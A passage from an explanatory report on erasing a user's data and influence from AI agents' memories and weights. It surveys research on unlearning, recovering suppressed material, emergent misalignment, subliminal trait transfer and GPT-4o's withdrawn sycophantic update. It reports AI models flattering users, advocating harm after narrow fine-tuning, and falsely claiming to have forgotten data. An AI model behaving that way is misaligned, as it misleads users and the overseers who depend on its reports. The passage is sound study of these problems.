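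The protection depends heavily on what the developer counts as one person's data. If the bound applies to each message and Dana sent 300 messages, the ε for all her messages together is 300 times as large. An ε of 0.1 becomes 30, which makes the limit meaningless, so Dana needs a bound that covers everything she contributed.

This guarantee covers any effect on the model, including a change in how cautious it is, not only text that someone could extract. It is therefore closer to the counterfactual standard than any test for leaked phrases is. Both still let the model learn a habit that many of her colleagues share.

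Bogen and colleagues report that some researchers argue a model trained this way doesn't need unlearning. Xu and colleagues object that limiting the influence of data doesn't fulfill a later request to remove particular data. Both points seem right. Dana's effect on the weights may be negligible, but the provider would still have to delete her conversations from the training set. The noise also makes the model less accurate, even before anyone requests a deletion.

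### Text that comes back after retraining

A model retrained from scratch can still reproduce text that the developer removed from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that the model completed exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them.

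The researchers then removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model still completed about 1 per cent of the passages. When they checked a random few of those that a model could still complete after the exact deletion, they found near-duplicates in the training data every time. After the stricter deletion, more of the completed passages were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. Much of what models complete is boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran a replication with another small model, and software licences were prominent among the memorised texts.

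Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from altered copies alone. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 scrambled versions of a recent text that the models hadn't seen. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word when about half the tokens in each version were replaced at random.

If Dana's colleagues quoted her emails with small changes, deleting her own copies may not stop the model from reciting the emails. A test of the deletion can also wrongly suggest that her data remains, because many people write things like "Stop listing everything that could go wrong," and a model may complete that sentence without ever having seen Dana's version.

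### Removal, suppression and the law

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of the weights. Suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs, either by changing its weights or by putting a filter around it. Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee achieving the other.

Removing data from a model's training set may not stop the model from producing what the data contained. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training set contained no unlicensed, copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a close likeness of him because people had shared their own photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a language model might infer someone's illness after their records are removed, using the records of similar people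 and a few details in the prompt.

A developer can also suppress an output without removing the data, and may have to keep the data to do it. For example, a filter that stops a model from printing Dana's phone number has to recognise the number.

Whether a person needs removal or suppression depends on the complaint. If Dana objects that the provider used her conversations without a valid legal basis, removal addresses that and a filter doesn't. If she is worried about what the model might tell people about her, removal alone may not help. Bogen and colleagues expect suppression to be good enough for some legal purposes, based on whether the developer made a reasonable effort, but not where a law requires removing training data. They also object to judging either method only by prompting the model, since a model's test outputs are not the same as what its weights contain.

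### Behaviour that survives suppression

Suppressing particular texts can leave the behaviour they show almost unchanged. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried to make models forget a manner, such as rudeness or flattery, that users can bring out with an instruction. In tests on rudeness in Llama-3.1-8B, an existing method called NPO reduced a measure of how much of the original rude answers the model could reproduce from 0.219 to 0.042. But the model gave other rude answers instead, and its score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 on a scale where 100 means that the rudeness has gone.

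Gradient ascent and RMU left the models barely able to write, with answers scoring 1.1 and 1.0 out of 100 for quality. That is why the models weren't rude, and why the two methods scored far higher, at 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100.

Li and colleagues then designed a method that targets the behaviour itself. It compares the model's internal activity when it answers the same question rudely and politely, finds the direction that separates the two, and trains the weights to move away from the rude side and towards the polite answer. Across six models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, it suppressed the unwanted manner and kept answers coherent, but moderately reduced general ability. A provider might be able to use a similar method to reduce curtness. But the method moves a model towards answers the developer has chosen, which may differ from those it would have given without Dana's influence.

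### Forgotten material that returns

Material a developer has suppressed can return when somebody changes the model again. Xu and colleagues list several ways researchers have recovered it, including further training, compression, hostile prompts and asking the same question many times.

Further training can restore suppressed data because suppression may leave most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little related text is enough to reconnect it. If a provider keeps training on its users' conversations, Dana's colleagues could unintentionally restore what the provider had suppressed.

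Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights to save memory. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318 and the compressed format keeps one decimal place, the weight rounds to 0.3 either way.

Some newer methods try to prevent this. PISCES looks for the directions in the weights that represent a concept and edits them. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it resisted retraining better than the other methods tested, but it leaves in place anything its search doesn't find. Another method, LAU, repeatedly attacks the model during unlearning and trains it to resist, which may protect it only against similar attacks. Xu and colleagues recommend testing again after every later change to the model. They also recommend testing with strings the model never learned, because a strong enough attack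 can make a model output almost anything.

### Side effects and scale

Unlearning can leave a model's other abilities mostly intact. Xu and colleagues describe ReGLU, which restricts the changes to small adapters and steers them away from what the model should keep. It reduced one model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and hacking to 35.1 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and the model kept at least 95 per cent of its score on a general test. ToolDelete made a model unlearn a fifth of its software tools. Performance on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the remaining tools hardly changed.

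Both of these targets have fairly clear boundaries, but one person's office conversations overlap with everybody else's, which makes it harder to remove hers without affecting theirs. Standard tests may also miss the damage, because a model can keep its general knowledge score while losing something that no test covers. Xu and colleagues cite work in which removing a narrow piece of knowledge made a model misbehave more broadly.

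Most tests remove one batch of data from one model. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would receive requests every day, and later updates could weaken earlier deletions. One system, O³, handles a series of requests by training separate adapters and using a detector to decide when to activate them. This limits interference between requests but requires more storage and computation. The original weights also still contain the data, so the model could use it whenever the detector fails to activate the right adapter.

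### Removing someone's feedback

Ratings are the training data most closely related to a model's values, since they show which of two answers is better. There is little research on removing them.

Liu and colleagues, whose work on human feedback supplied the reward formulas, came closest. They wanted to find out which ratings had led a model to give a bad answer and then undo them. Their method has three steps:

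1. The software looks for a small set of past comparisons that together account for the high reward of the bad answer.
2. It runs the reward model's training backwards on those comparisons, lowering the reward for answers like that one.
3. It trains the assistant against the corrected reward model, but only on the prompts that went wrong, and holds it close to its old behaviour elsewhere.

The second step alone wouldn't change the assistant, because it has already learned from the old reward model and would keep its habits until the developer retrained it. The researchers also couldn't use existing methods to unlearn a rating directly from the assistant, because a rating compares two answers and the assistant produces only one.

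The method improved answers. On a set of everyday dialogues, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way beat its starting version 68.3 per cent of the time, and 76.4 per cent after the correction. But the goal of better answers conflicts with deletion. Liu and colleagues rejected retraining without the bad ratings partly because those ratings might be helping with other prompts. Someone who asks for erasure wants their data's influence removed everywhere, including where it helps.

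*Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) applies unlearning to preference data, but its aim is to make models behave well more efficiently, not to honor deletion requests. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses users' deletion requests for agents that learn by trial and error. It observes that most unlearning research assumes data points that are "static and independently processed". That assumption fails for an agent that learns from its own actions, because what it learns from one user affects what it tries next and therefore what it learns from others.

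A direct test would be to train one assistant on an office's ratings and another on the same ratings without Dana's, apply an unlearning method to the first, and compare how the two rank speed and caution. The toy example with 100 comparisons suggests that the gap between them could be large before unlearning, and nobody yet knows how much of it unlearning would close.

### Cleaning memory and weights together

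When an operator deletes something from only an agent's memory store or only its trained model, the agent can relearn it from the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow. If the company cleans the memory but the model has learned to be brisk, the assistant may write new notes favouring short answers. If the provider cleans the weights but the notes remain, the assistant reads them and behaves as before, and the provider may then train the next model on its conversations.

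Their method, published in February 2026, cleans the memory first, so that the update to the weights doesn't teach the model the same material again. The software blocks the deleted records from searches, follows the links to everything derived from them, and deletes what depended on them alone. It then trains the weights to minimise:

L = L(keep) + λT² × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the model's error on data it should retain. In the second, p is the model's distribution of possible answers to the questions it should forget, and p₀ is the distribution from a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. This aims to make the model unsure, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong. T controls how spread out the distributions are, and λ controls how strongly training pushes the model to forget.

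The test used a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries, with 100 exam questions as the material to forget. The last column of the table shows the score of an attack designed to detect whether a question was in the training data, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the researchers cleaned | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on other test questions | Attack score |
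|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory gave the best result in every column. In a separate trial, the agent's searches found the target entries every time before deletion and never afterwards. Ordinary gradient ascent and NPO, applied only to the weights, left the model answering about 90 per cent of the target questions correctly. With a different set of 1,000 questions, NPO reduced accuracy on other medical benchmarks to 62 per cent, while the joint method scored 90 per cent.

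The fall in accuracy from 89.3 to 73.0 per cent is weak evidence of forgetting. Wang and colleagues count lower accuracy as better forgetting, but the original model did no better on the questions it was supposed to forget than on test questions it hadn't been trained on. A model trained without the questions to be forgotten would probably also get about 90 per cent of them right, so 73 per cent is too low by the counterfactual standard. The attack score is better evidence because it moved towards the value expected for such a model.

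Exam questions are also very different from preferences. The memory step keeps anything that still has another source, so it would leave Dana's general rule in place, because that rule is partly based on her colleagues' thanks for short answers. The method also assumes that one operator controls both the memory and the weights. Dana's employer controls only the memory, and the provider may not retrain for months. Until then, a model that gives brisk answers could keep adding notes to the memory the company has just cleaned.

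## Whether deletion reverses a change in values

Deleting a person's data can reverse a change in an agent's values if the deletion reaches everything that carries the change and other people's data wouldn't have produced it anyway. In most of the failures researchers have recorded, one of these conditions was not met. There is little direct evidence. In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues class the residual influence of deleted records as untested for the editable memory systems they cover.

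### A revoked preference

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which a user had revoked a preference against one of two similar providers. The researchers tried deleting the memory record and several other methods.

| What the operator did | Avoided the provider |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Deleted the memory record | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 100% |
| Removed listed words throughout the session and rebuilt it | 100% |
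| Removed the source text but kept summaries and plans | 80% |
| Replayed or fully reset the session without the preference | 32% |

The preference still added 68 percentage points to the 32 per cent baseline after the operator deleted the record, and 48 points after the operator deleted the source text. The agent never gave the preference as its reason, whichever method the operator used.

Removing listed words failed because the list didn't include the provider's name. When the researchers added the name to the list and also removed it from the summaries and plans, avoidance fell to 35 per cent. Adding the name made no difference if the summaries and plans were left unchanged. An operator could remove the name of a blacklisted supplier in the same way, but this wouldn't work for Dana's preference, which has no fixed wording.

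The two providers were almost equally good, so a slight influence was enough to decide the choice. An agent choosing between a safe payment and an obvious fraud might show less residue. Yao and colleagues also didn't report this test for deleting the source and everything derived from it without a replay. Such a deletion should reduce avoidance to about 32 per cent, since nothing left in the session would carry the preference, but this is only a prediction.

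### A restored self-description

Tallam tested a different repair on an agent whose original self-description instructed it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for decisive answers and few caveats, then had the agent build up memories from users who wanted the same. One of their messages read: "if there is uncertainty, compress it. do not lead with caveats." Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description and left the memory unchanged.

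A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. Tallam calls the share of the shift that remained the hysteresis ratio, after the term for a system that doesn't return to its old state when the cause of a change is removed:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

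A ratio of 0 means the restoration reversed the whole shift, and 1 means it reversed none of it. The same calculation on Tallam's other scores gives 0.65 for the push towards immediate action and 0.94 for the loss of thoroughness. Almost none of the thoroughness came back, even though the file again told the agent to be careful. The calculation on Yao and colleagues' figures gives 1 for deleting the record, 0.71 for removing the source text and 0 for replay.

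For Dana's employer, this means that rewriting the self-description isn't enough while her notes are still in the store. The test doesn't support a broader conclusion, because the memories Tallam kept were instructions to be quick, and an agent would be expected to follow them. The test also used only five tasks and one small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

Tallam then ran a larger pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and no judge. It used vectors to measure how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, but they may not confirm the earlier result. The memory in this pilot was 50 routine technical questions and answers that didn't mention speed or caveats, so it's unclear what preference it could have carried. Agents with the edited self-description and no memory also moved about as far from the original (0.153 for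 GPT-4o-mini and 0.130 for Haiku) as agents with the restored self-description and the memory (0.149 and 0.145). Perhaps any extra text in the prompt moves the answers by about this much. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't distinguish this from a lasting effect of the edit, and has designed a study of 2,700 answers that adds irrelevant filler text as a comparison.

That study will also restore the self-description and empty the memory at the same time. Tallam points out that the result is already known, because a hosted model keeps nothing between requests. With both files reset, the model receives exactly the text it received at the start, so it must behave as it did then, apart from randomness. As long as nobody has retrained the model, a value change of this kind must be in the stored text, but it is difficult to find without discarding everything else.

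### Erasing one technique

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with a body to control and no task. The agents recorded what they learned in two text files. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks.

The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, then gave it an hour to build as many five-block towers as it could. Its average over five attempts fell from six towers to two, the most that the island's original 12 blocks allow. Its scores on three other goals didn't change. On this goal, the edited agent performed much like agents with no experience of the island, most of which also built no more than two towers.

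A second erasure is closer to Dana's case because it removed a bad rule. One agent had noted, wrongly, that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the worst tower builders in the group. After every mention of that belief was deleted, it built significantly taller towers.

After the third erasure removed its notes on throwing blocks in mid-jump, an agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But it got more objects there in total, probably because it went back to carrying them, which is slower but more reliable. Deleting one item can therefore change behaviour in unintended ways, in this case for the better.

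These results are consistent with the others because the preference in Yao and colleagues' test survived in summaries and plans, while Cloos and colleagues cleaned both files and started a new session. Cloos and colleagues also erased something unusually easy to find, since an agent either mentions rock-throwing or it doesn't, and it can't do the trick without the information. Briskness is harder to find because it can affect the wording of every note in the store, and a model doesn't need instructions to leave out a warning. Cloos and colleagues also edited only three agents, which they had selected for the purpose.

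### Narrow training with broad effects

Once data have changed a model's weights, there is no text to search, and the effects may extend beyond the subject of the data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) describes the best-known example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also began to advocate harm to humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the intention behind the data seems to matter.

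Epifano tested how well deleting bad training data reduces misaligned answers. The training set mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with as many ordinary chats. After training on the full set, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 28.5 per cent of the time on 56 open questions, according to a judge model. Epifano then trained new versions after either deleting some of the bad advice or replacing it with correct answers to the same questions.

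| Share of bad advice treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each version came from fresh training runs that never included the deleted examples, so the deletion was exact. Removing half the bad advice barely changed the misalignment, because the remaining half was enough to cause it. With only three runs per version, small differences such as the one in the first row could be due to chance, but deletion also had little effect with a second model.

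Other attempts have had similar results. Epifano reports that Lee and colleagues removed the training documents that seemed most responsible for seven behaviours of the model OLMo 3. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing documents at random. Lee and colleagues suspect that training had brought out behaviours the model already had, rather than teaching it new ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports that suspicion. It identifies a small set of patterns that exist in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on any of four unrelated kinds of bad data uses these same patterns. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. Editing the weights after training left the disposition in place,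 which suggests that it may be hard to remove later.

There is also evidence against a single common cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers sharply reduced misalignment by changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from requests for advice to coding tasks. They also identified a pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but removing that pattern from a copy trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned. The effect occurs in many settings, but how far it spreads depends on details that a provider may not think to check.

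All of this work used deliberately harmful data, and Dana's requests for short answers weren't harmful in that sense. It is an open question whether they could make a model careless about subjects she never raised. If they did, a provider that looked only at invoices would miss the change.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person can at least read the bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could pass the same way.

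An assistant that had absorbed Dana's impatience might therefore pass it on to any model the provider trained on its output, even if that output was only tables of figures. Nothing in those tables would match her deletion request. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even someone who traced the behaviour to the right data couldn't see how the two were related. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that in chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before, a trait that reached the first student weakened only slowly afterwards.

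But most influence probably doesn't travel this way. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 notes that the traits were simple, like favourite animals and trees, and its example is a teacher and student built on the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and on whether the prompt matched the one in training, and that it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found systematic transfer between related traits, but cites two other groups who found the phenomenon brittle. A provider has more reason to worry about Dana's conversations in the training set than about hidden signals in a spreadsheet.

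### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model, which hundreds of millions of people used, flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It took about a day to restore the previous version.

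OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Ordinary users had therefore helped change the model's values without intending to.

The rollback fixed the problem without any deletion. It worked because OpenAI had kept the old version and people noticed the problem within days. Erasing one user's ratings would not have helped, and finding the set of ratings that mattered would have taken far longer than a day. The rollback did not improve privacy, because users who wanted their ratings erased would still have had to ask.

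### Four sessions and one rule

The ratings are an example of joint causation, where many contributions together produce a change that none produced alone. A smaller case makes it easier to work out what each person is owed.

Suppose the office assistant writes a general rule once users have asked for the same thing in three separate sessions. Dana, Eli, Farah and Greg each ask for short answers without caveats in a separate session, and the assistant writes the rule. The twin is the same assistant, except that it never had the removed sessions.

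| Sessions removed | Sessions left | Does the twin have the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's | 3 | Yes |
| Eli's | 3 | Yes |
| Dana's and Eli's | 2 | No |

If only Dana asks for erasure, the counterfactual standard entitles her to have her session deleted, along with any note that came from it alone, and to have the assistant stop counting her towards the rule. It doesn't entitle her to have the rule removed, because the office would have had it without her. If Eli also asks a month later, the rule has to go because both of them have withdrawn, and it would make no difference if Eli had asked first. Farah and Greg lose a rule they wanted, which is fair enough, since their two sessions were never enough to create it.

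A company could easily make the mistake of checking Eli's request against the original history, finding that three of the four sessions would remain, and keeping the rule. If it handled all four requests this way, one at a time, it would end up with a rule that no remaining session supports. To avoid this, it has to test each request against the sessions left after the earlier deletions, so it needs a record of which sessions support the rule.

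Some people might prefer to divide the responsibility. One standard method, the Shapley value, adds the sessions in every possible order and counts how often each one brings the total to three. Each session does so in a quarter of the orders, so each person is a quarter responsible. This would be useful for splitting a bill, but the company can't delete a quarter of a rule, and weakening the rule by a quarter would give Dana something that the twin doesn't have.

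The example also assumes that the four sessions are independent. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how that assumption can fail. When an agent answers from a memory and then saves its answer as a new memory, one source starts to look like several that agree. This happened in all four memory designs the researchers tested. The effect persisted after someone had corrected the original and the agent had answered 30 more questions. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the work doesn't show how common such echoes are. But if the assistant only repeated Dana's preference in Greg's session and Greg said "fine", then only three of the four requests were independent, and removing Dana's should end the rule.

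Training data can be much more redundant than this. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which gave it a misalignment rate of about 45 per cent. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Training on a random 5 per cent, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on everything. If twenty people had each supplied a twentieth of the dataset, nineteen could have withdrawn their data and the model might have been no less misaligned.

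Deletions may also have no visible effect for a long time and then a large one. In one simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety held steady as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. Values may change just as abruptly when memories are deleted, so a company that sees no change after ten deletion requests could still see a large one after the eleventh.

### Deletion, rollback, reset and counter-training

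Dana's employer has four remedies. Rollback restores a saved copy of the agent from before the change. A reset clears the memory and starts again. The other two are forms of counter-training, which teaches the agent the opposite of what it learned, either by training the model on careful answers or by adding new instructions to the memory.

| Remedy | Dana's data | Omar's advice | What colleagues lose |
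|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Gone, if the company reaches every copy | Improves only if nothing else supports the rule | Whatever depended on her data |
| Rollback to February | Gone from the running agent, but still in newer copies | As it was in February | Everything the assistant has learned since |
| Reset | Gone from the memory | Whatever the underlying model does by default | Everything |
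| Counter-training | Still there | Can become careful again | Little, if it works as intended |

Rollback is the most predictable of these. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers restored a robot's saved memory, and it repeated its earlier movements exactly. Clearing the memory instead made the robot less successful at its task. Rollback has to happen early, because it also removes later notes. After two days, the office would lose two days of notes, but Dana's influence built up over eight months, so undoing all of it would mean losing eight months of notes.

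Resetting an agent's memory removes bad influences. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents whose memories have gone wrong, found that removing the memory substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. But clearing too much can make an agent less accurate and may not make it safer. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a repair that weakens all suspicious memories after an attack, then restores those that prove harmless. Without the second step, an agent working on hospital records got 67 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85 per cent at the best setting. A second agent's accuracy fell from 61 to 38 per cent, and one attack that the full repair had blocked succeeded every time.

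Counter-training can greatly reduce misalignment without deleting anything. Epifano took the models trained on all the bad medical advice and trained them for another 107 steps on correct answers, which reduced misalignment from 28.5 to 2.4 per cent. Correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well, reducing it to 2.5 per cent, so the provider doesn't need to know which examples caused the problem. Extra training on ordinary chats reduced it only to 14.9 per cent.

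This may have hidden the tendency rather than removed it. Epifano didn't test whether the repair would survive more training. In work by Dubiński and colleagues that Epifano cites, a model passed the usual questions after such treatment but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. An assistant repaired this way might be careful in every test but brisk again when somebody writes like Dana.

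The easiest approach is to add an instruction to the memory, and Tallam's first experiment in effect tested this. The agent read instructions to be careful in its restored self-description and to be quick in its notes, and it mostly followed the notes. It would be better to stop the agent from using the notes at all. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* suggests that an expired or revoked memory could stay in an archive for auditors, with no authority over what the agent does next. That would protect Omar, but it wouldn't satisfy Dana, whose data would still be there.

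Waiting is unlikely to reverse a change in values. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that stored experiences from harmless tasks became less safe almost immediately, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept falling.

No single remedy meets both needs, so the company would do better to treat them separately. It should delete Dana's data because she asked it to, whether or not that changes the assistant. It also owes Omar sound advice about invoices, and would owe him that even if Dana had never asked for anything. In April, it could have given the assistant a firm rule about new bank details.

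### Reasons not to undo everything

Deletion can remove lessons that make an agent more cautious. Suppose Dana once lost money to a fake invoice and taught the assistant to check the sender's address. If her deletion request removes that lesson, the assistant may miss the next fake invoice. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that loses a safety-critical memory has no record that the constraint existed, and that the loss is permanent unless someone restores the memory.

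An agent whose memory shrinks keeps general skills, like reading an invoice, but can lose what it has learned about one particular place, as the missing towers on the island show. *Forget to Improve* (2026) argues that the skills remain because they are in the model's weights, and that many stored experiences aren't worth the space they take up. When deletion does remove a useful lesson, it is better to put the lesson back deliberately than to assume that little was lost. "Check the sender's address" is sensible advice that needs no personal data from Dana, and a manager can adopt it as company policy. The same manager could also readopt "leave out caveats", but then somebody at the company would have made that decision and could be asked to explain it.

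**Deletion can skew an agent's memory towards people who don't request it.** Suppose six employees have asked the assistant for warnings and four have asked for speed. If three of the six have their data erased and none of the four do, the remaining requests favour speed by four to three, although nobody has changed their mind. It seems plausible that people who worry about risk also worry about their data, in which case deletion would gradually make agents less cautious.

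That link is a guess, and the opposite could be true. An agent's memory is also skewed even before any deletions, because it reflects whoever talks to it most. Keeping people's data against their wishes would be a poor way to correct that skew. If the balance between speed and caution matters, the company should set it directly or ask a fair sample of staff, rather than let it depend on who happened to complain.

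Someone could use deletion requests to steer the assistant, keeping the messages that push it one way and erasing the rest. Paulo and colleagues found that removing the fifth of the bad advice that contributed most to misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to about 40 per cent, while removing the fifth that contributed least raised it to almost 55.

Few people could deliberately steer an agent's values through deletion. The researchers controlled the whole dataset and ranked the examples using the trained model itself, and rankings from other models worked less well. A user can remove only their own data, which at most returns the agent to the state it would have been in if they had said less. Anyone who wants to influence an assistant can do more by talking to it. The GDPR also lets a controller refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The operator is better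 placed to steer the agent than any user, because it can run the rankings and decides how thoroughly to honour each request. It could thoroughly remove the effects of users whose influence it dislikes and do the minimum for everyone else, so it should follow the same written procedure for every request.

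## How deletion could be verified

Suppose Dana's employer writes to her in December: "We have erased your data." That could mean any of four things:

1. **The record is gone.** Nobody can recover her messages.
2. **The derivatives are gone.** Nobody can recover the notes and rules that the assistant wrote from them.
3. **The weights are free of it.** No model still in use shows any effect of training on her conversations.
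4. **The behaviour is back.** The assistant advises Omar as it would have done if it had never received her data.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so the letter should state which of the four the company is claiming.

### Who can check what

| Claim | Dana | Her employer | An outside auditor | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record is gone | Ask for a copy of whatever the company still holds about her | Search the live store, logs and backups | Examine copies of the disks and test with planted secrets | Demand the same access, plus the company's procedures |
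| The derivatives are gone | Ask for the notes about her, though the reply may omit a rule that doesn't name her | Follow the provenance graph, if it has one | Question the agent and read the surviving memories | Demand the graph and the auditor's results |
| The weights are free of it | Ask the provider whether it trained on her conversations | Rely on its contract with the provider | Test the model for traces of her text, with the provider's help | Inspect training records or supervise a retraining |
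| The behaviour is back | Very little once she has left | Compare the assistant with a twin | Run the comparison independently | Require the comparison and set the pass mark |

Dana's best way to check is to request a copy of her personal data, which is her right under the GDPR. If the copy includes one of the assistant's notes, she has proof that the erasure failed. An empty reply is weaker evidence that it succeeded, because the company probably used the same search for both requests. If the search missed notes that call her "the ops manager" the first time, it will miss them again. She can't rely on the assistant's word either, since Ohrimenko found that assistants claim to have forgotten things they still have.

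Data protection authorities can audit a company and obtain access to its data and equipment. A complaint from one office is unlikely to prompt that much work, so the employer, or an auditor it pays, does most of the checking. The auditor then depends on what the memory software exposes. Ding and colleagues propose scoring agents on event logs and snapshots of their state, as well as on their answers. In a pilot, they identified information that such a check needs but current memory software doesn't provide.

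### Receipts and destroyed keys

A deletion receipt is the software's own record of what it deleted and when. *Forget the Lineage* mentions a system called ForgetAgent that deletes items across several layers of an agent's memory and issues such receipts. A receipt would help Dana show that the company had acted on her request, but it can cover only the copies that the software tracks. When Mem0 deleted memories, it copied their text into a history database, yet it could have issued an accurate receipt for each deletion.

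Destroying keys provides better evidence. An auditor with the store's current secret and all its files, including backups, can check that they no longer reveal Dana's messages or anything derived from them. The auditor can't tell whether somebody kept an earlier version of the secret. But if dedicated hardware holds the secret, the auditor can examine that hardware once to cover all requests.

### Planted secrets

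A canary lets an auditor test deletion without using anyone's real data. The auditor goes through five steps:

1. Invent a secret, such as a door code, and put it in an ordinary message to the agent.
2. Let the agent write its notes and summaries.
3. Check whether the secret reached them.
4. Ask the company to delete the message.
5. Look for the secret in the agent's answers, its memory and the raw contents of the disk.

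The third step is easy to skip. In a run of the LinEra test with a small model, the researchers planted 35 secrets, but the model copied only 14 of them exactly into its derived memories. The researchers couldn't use the other 21 to test whether a deletion method removes such copies, because there were none.

The fifth step needs a known false-positive rate, since a search can turn up a match by chance. LinEra includes one in its test of vectors. The test compares each secret with 99 decoys, which repeat the sentence with different numbers and names, and ranks all 100 versions by how close they come to a surviving vector. The true sentence would rank first by chance once in 100 attempts. After ordinary deletion, it ranked first for 26 of the 35 secrets.

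An auditor who plants 71 secrets and recovers none can conclude only that the true leak rate is at most 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 secrets. LinEra also has a mathematical proof, but most products would have only the test.

Planting a door code is a poor way to test whether Dana's preference was deleted, because the preference can affect the assistant without appearing anywhere. An auditor could instead plant an arbitrary preference, such as avoiding deliveries on Tuesdays, and check after deletion whether the assistant still avoids them. The auditor should do this on a copy of the system, because in a live office it would disrupt real deliveries.

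### Asking the agent

The most common test is to question the agent and check its answers for the deleted information. Yao and colleagues also put every question to a twin agent that had never received the information. Any apparent leak from the twin was a false positive, so they dropped every question that produced one. They also stopped using a language model as a judge because its false-positive rate was 34 per cent.

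An auditor who knows the deleted secret might give it away in a question. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the auditor choosing the questions sees only the agent's replies, and a separate scoring program holds the secret. The agent sees only the memory that remains after deletion.

Scoring can also miss real disclosures, so an auditor should keep the full replies. With one answer format, the models Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero for disclosure, although Mistral's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78. Scoring can miss partial disclosures too. When one of a code's three parts was missing from memory, every model scored zero, but Mistral still revealed the other two parts in all 104 cases of one test set.

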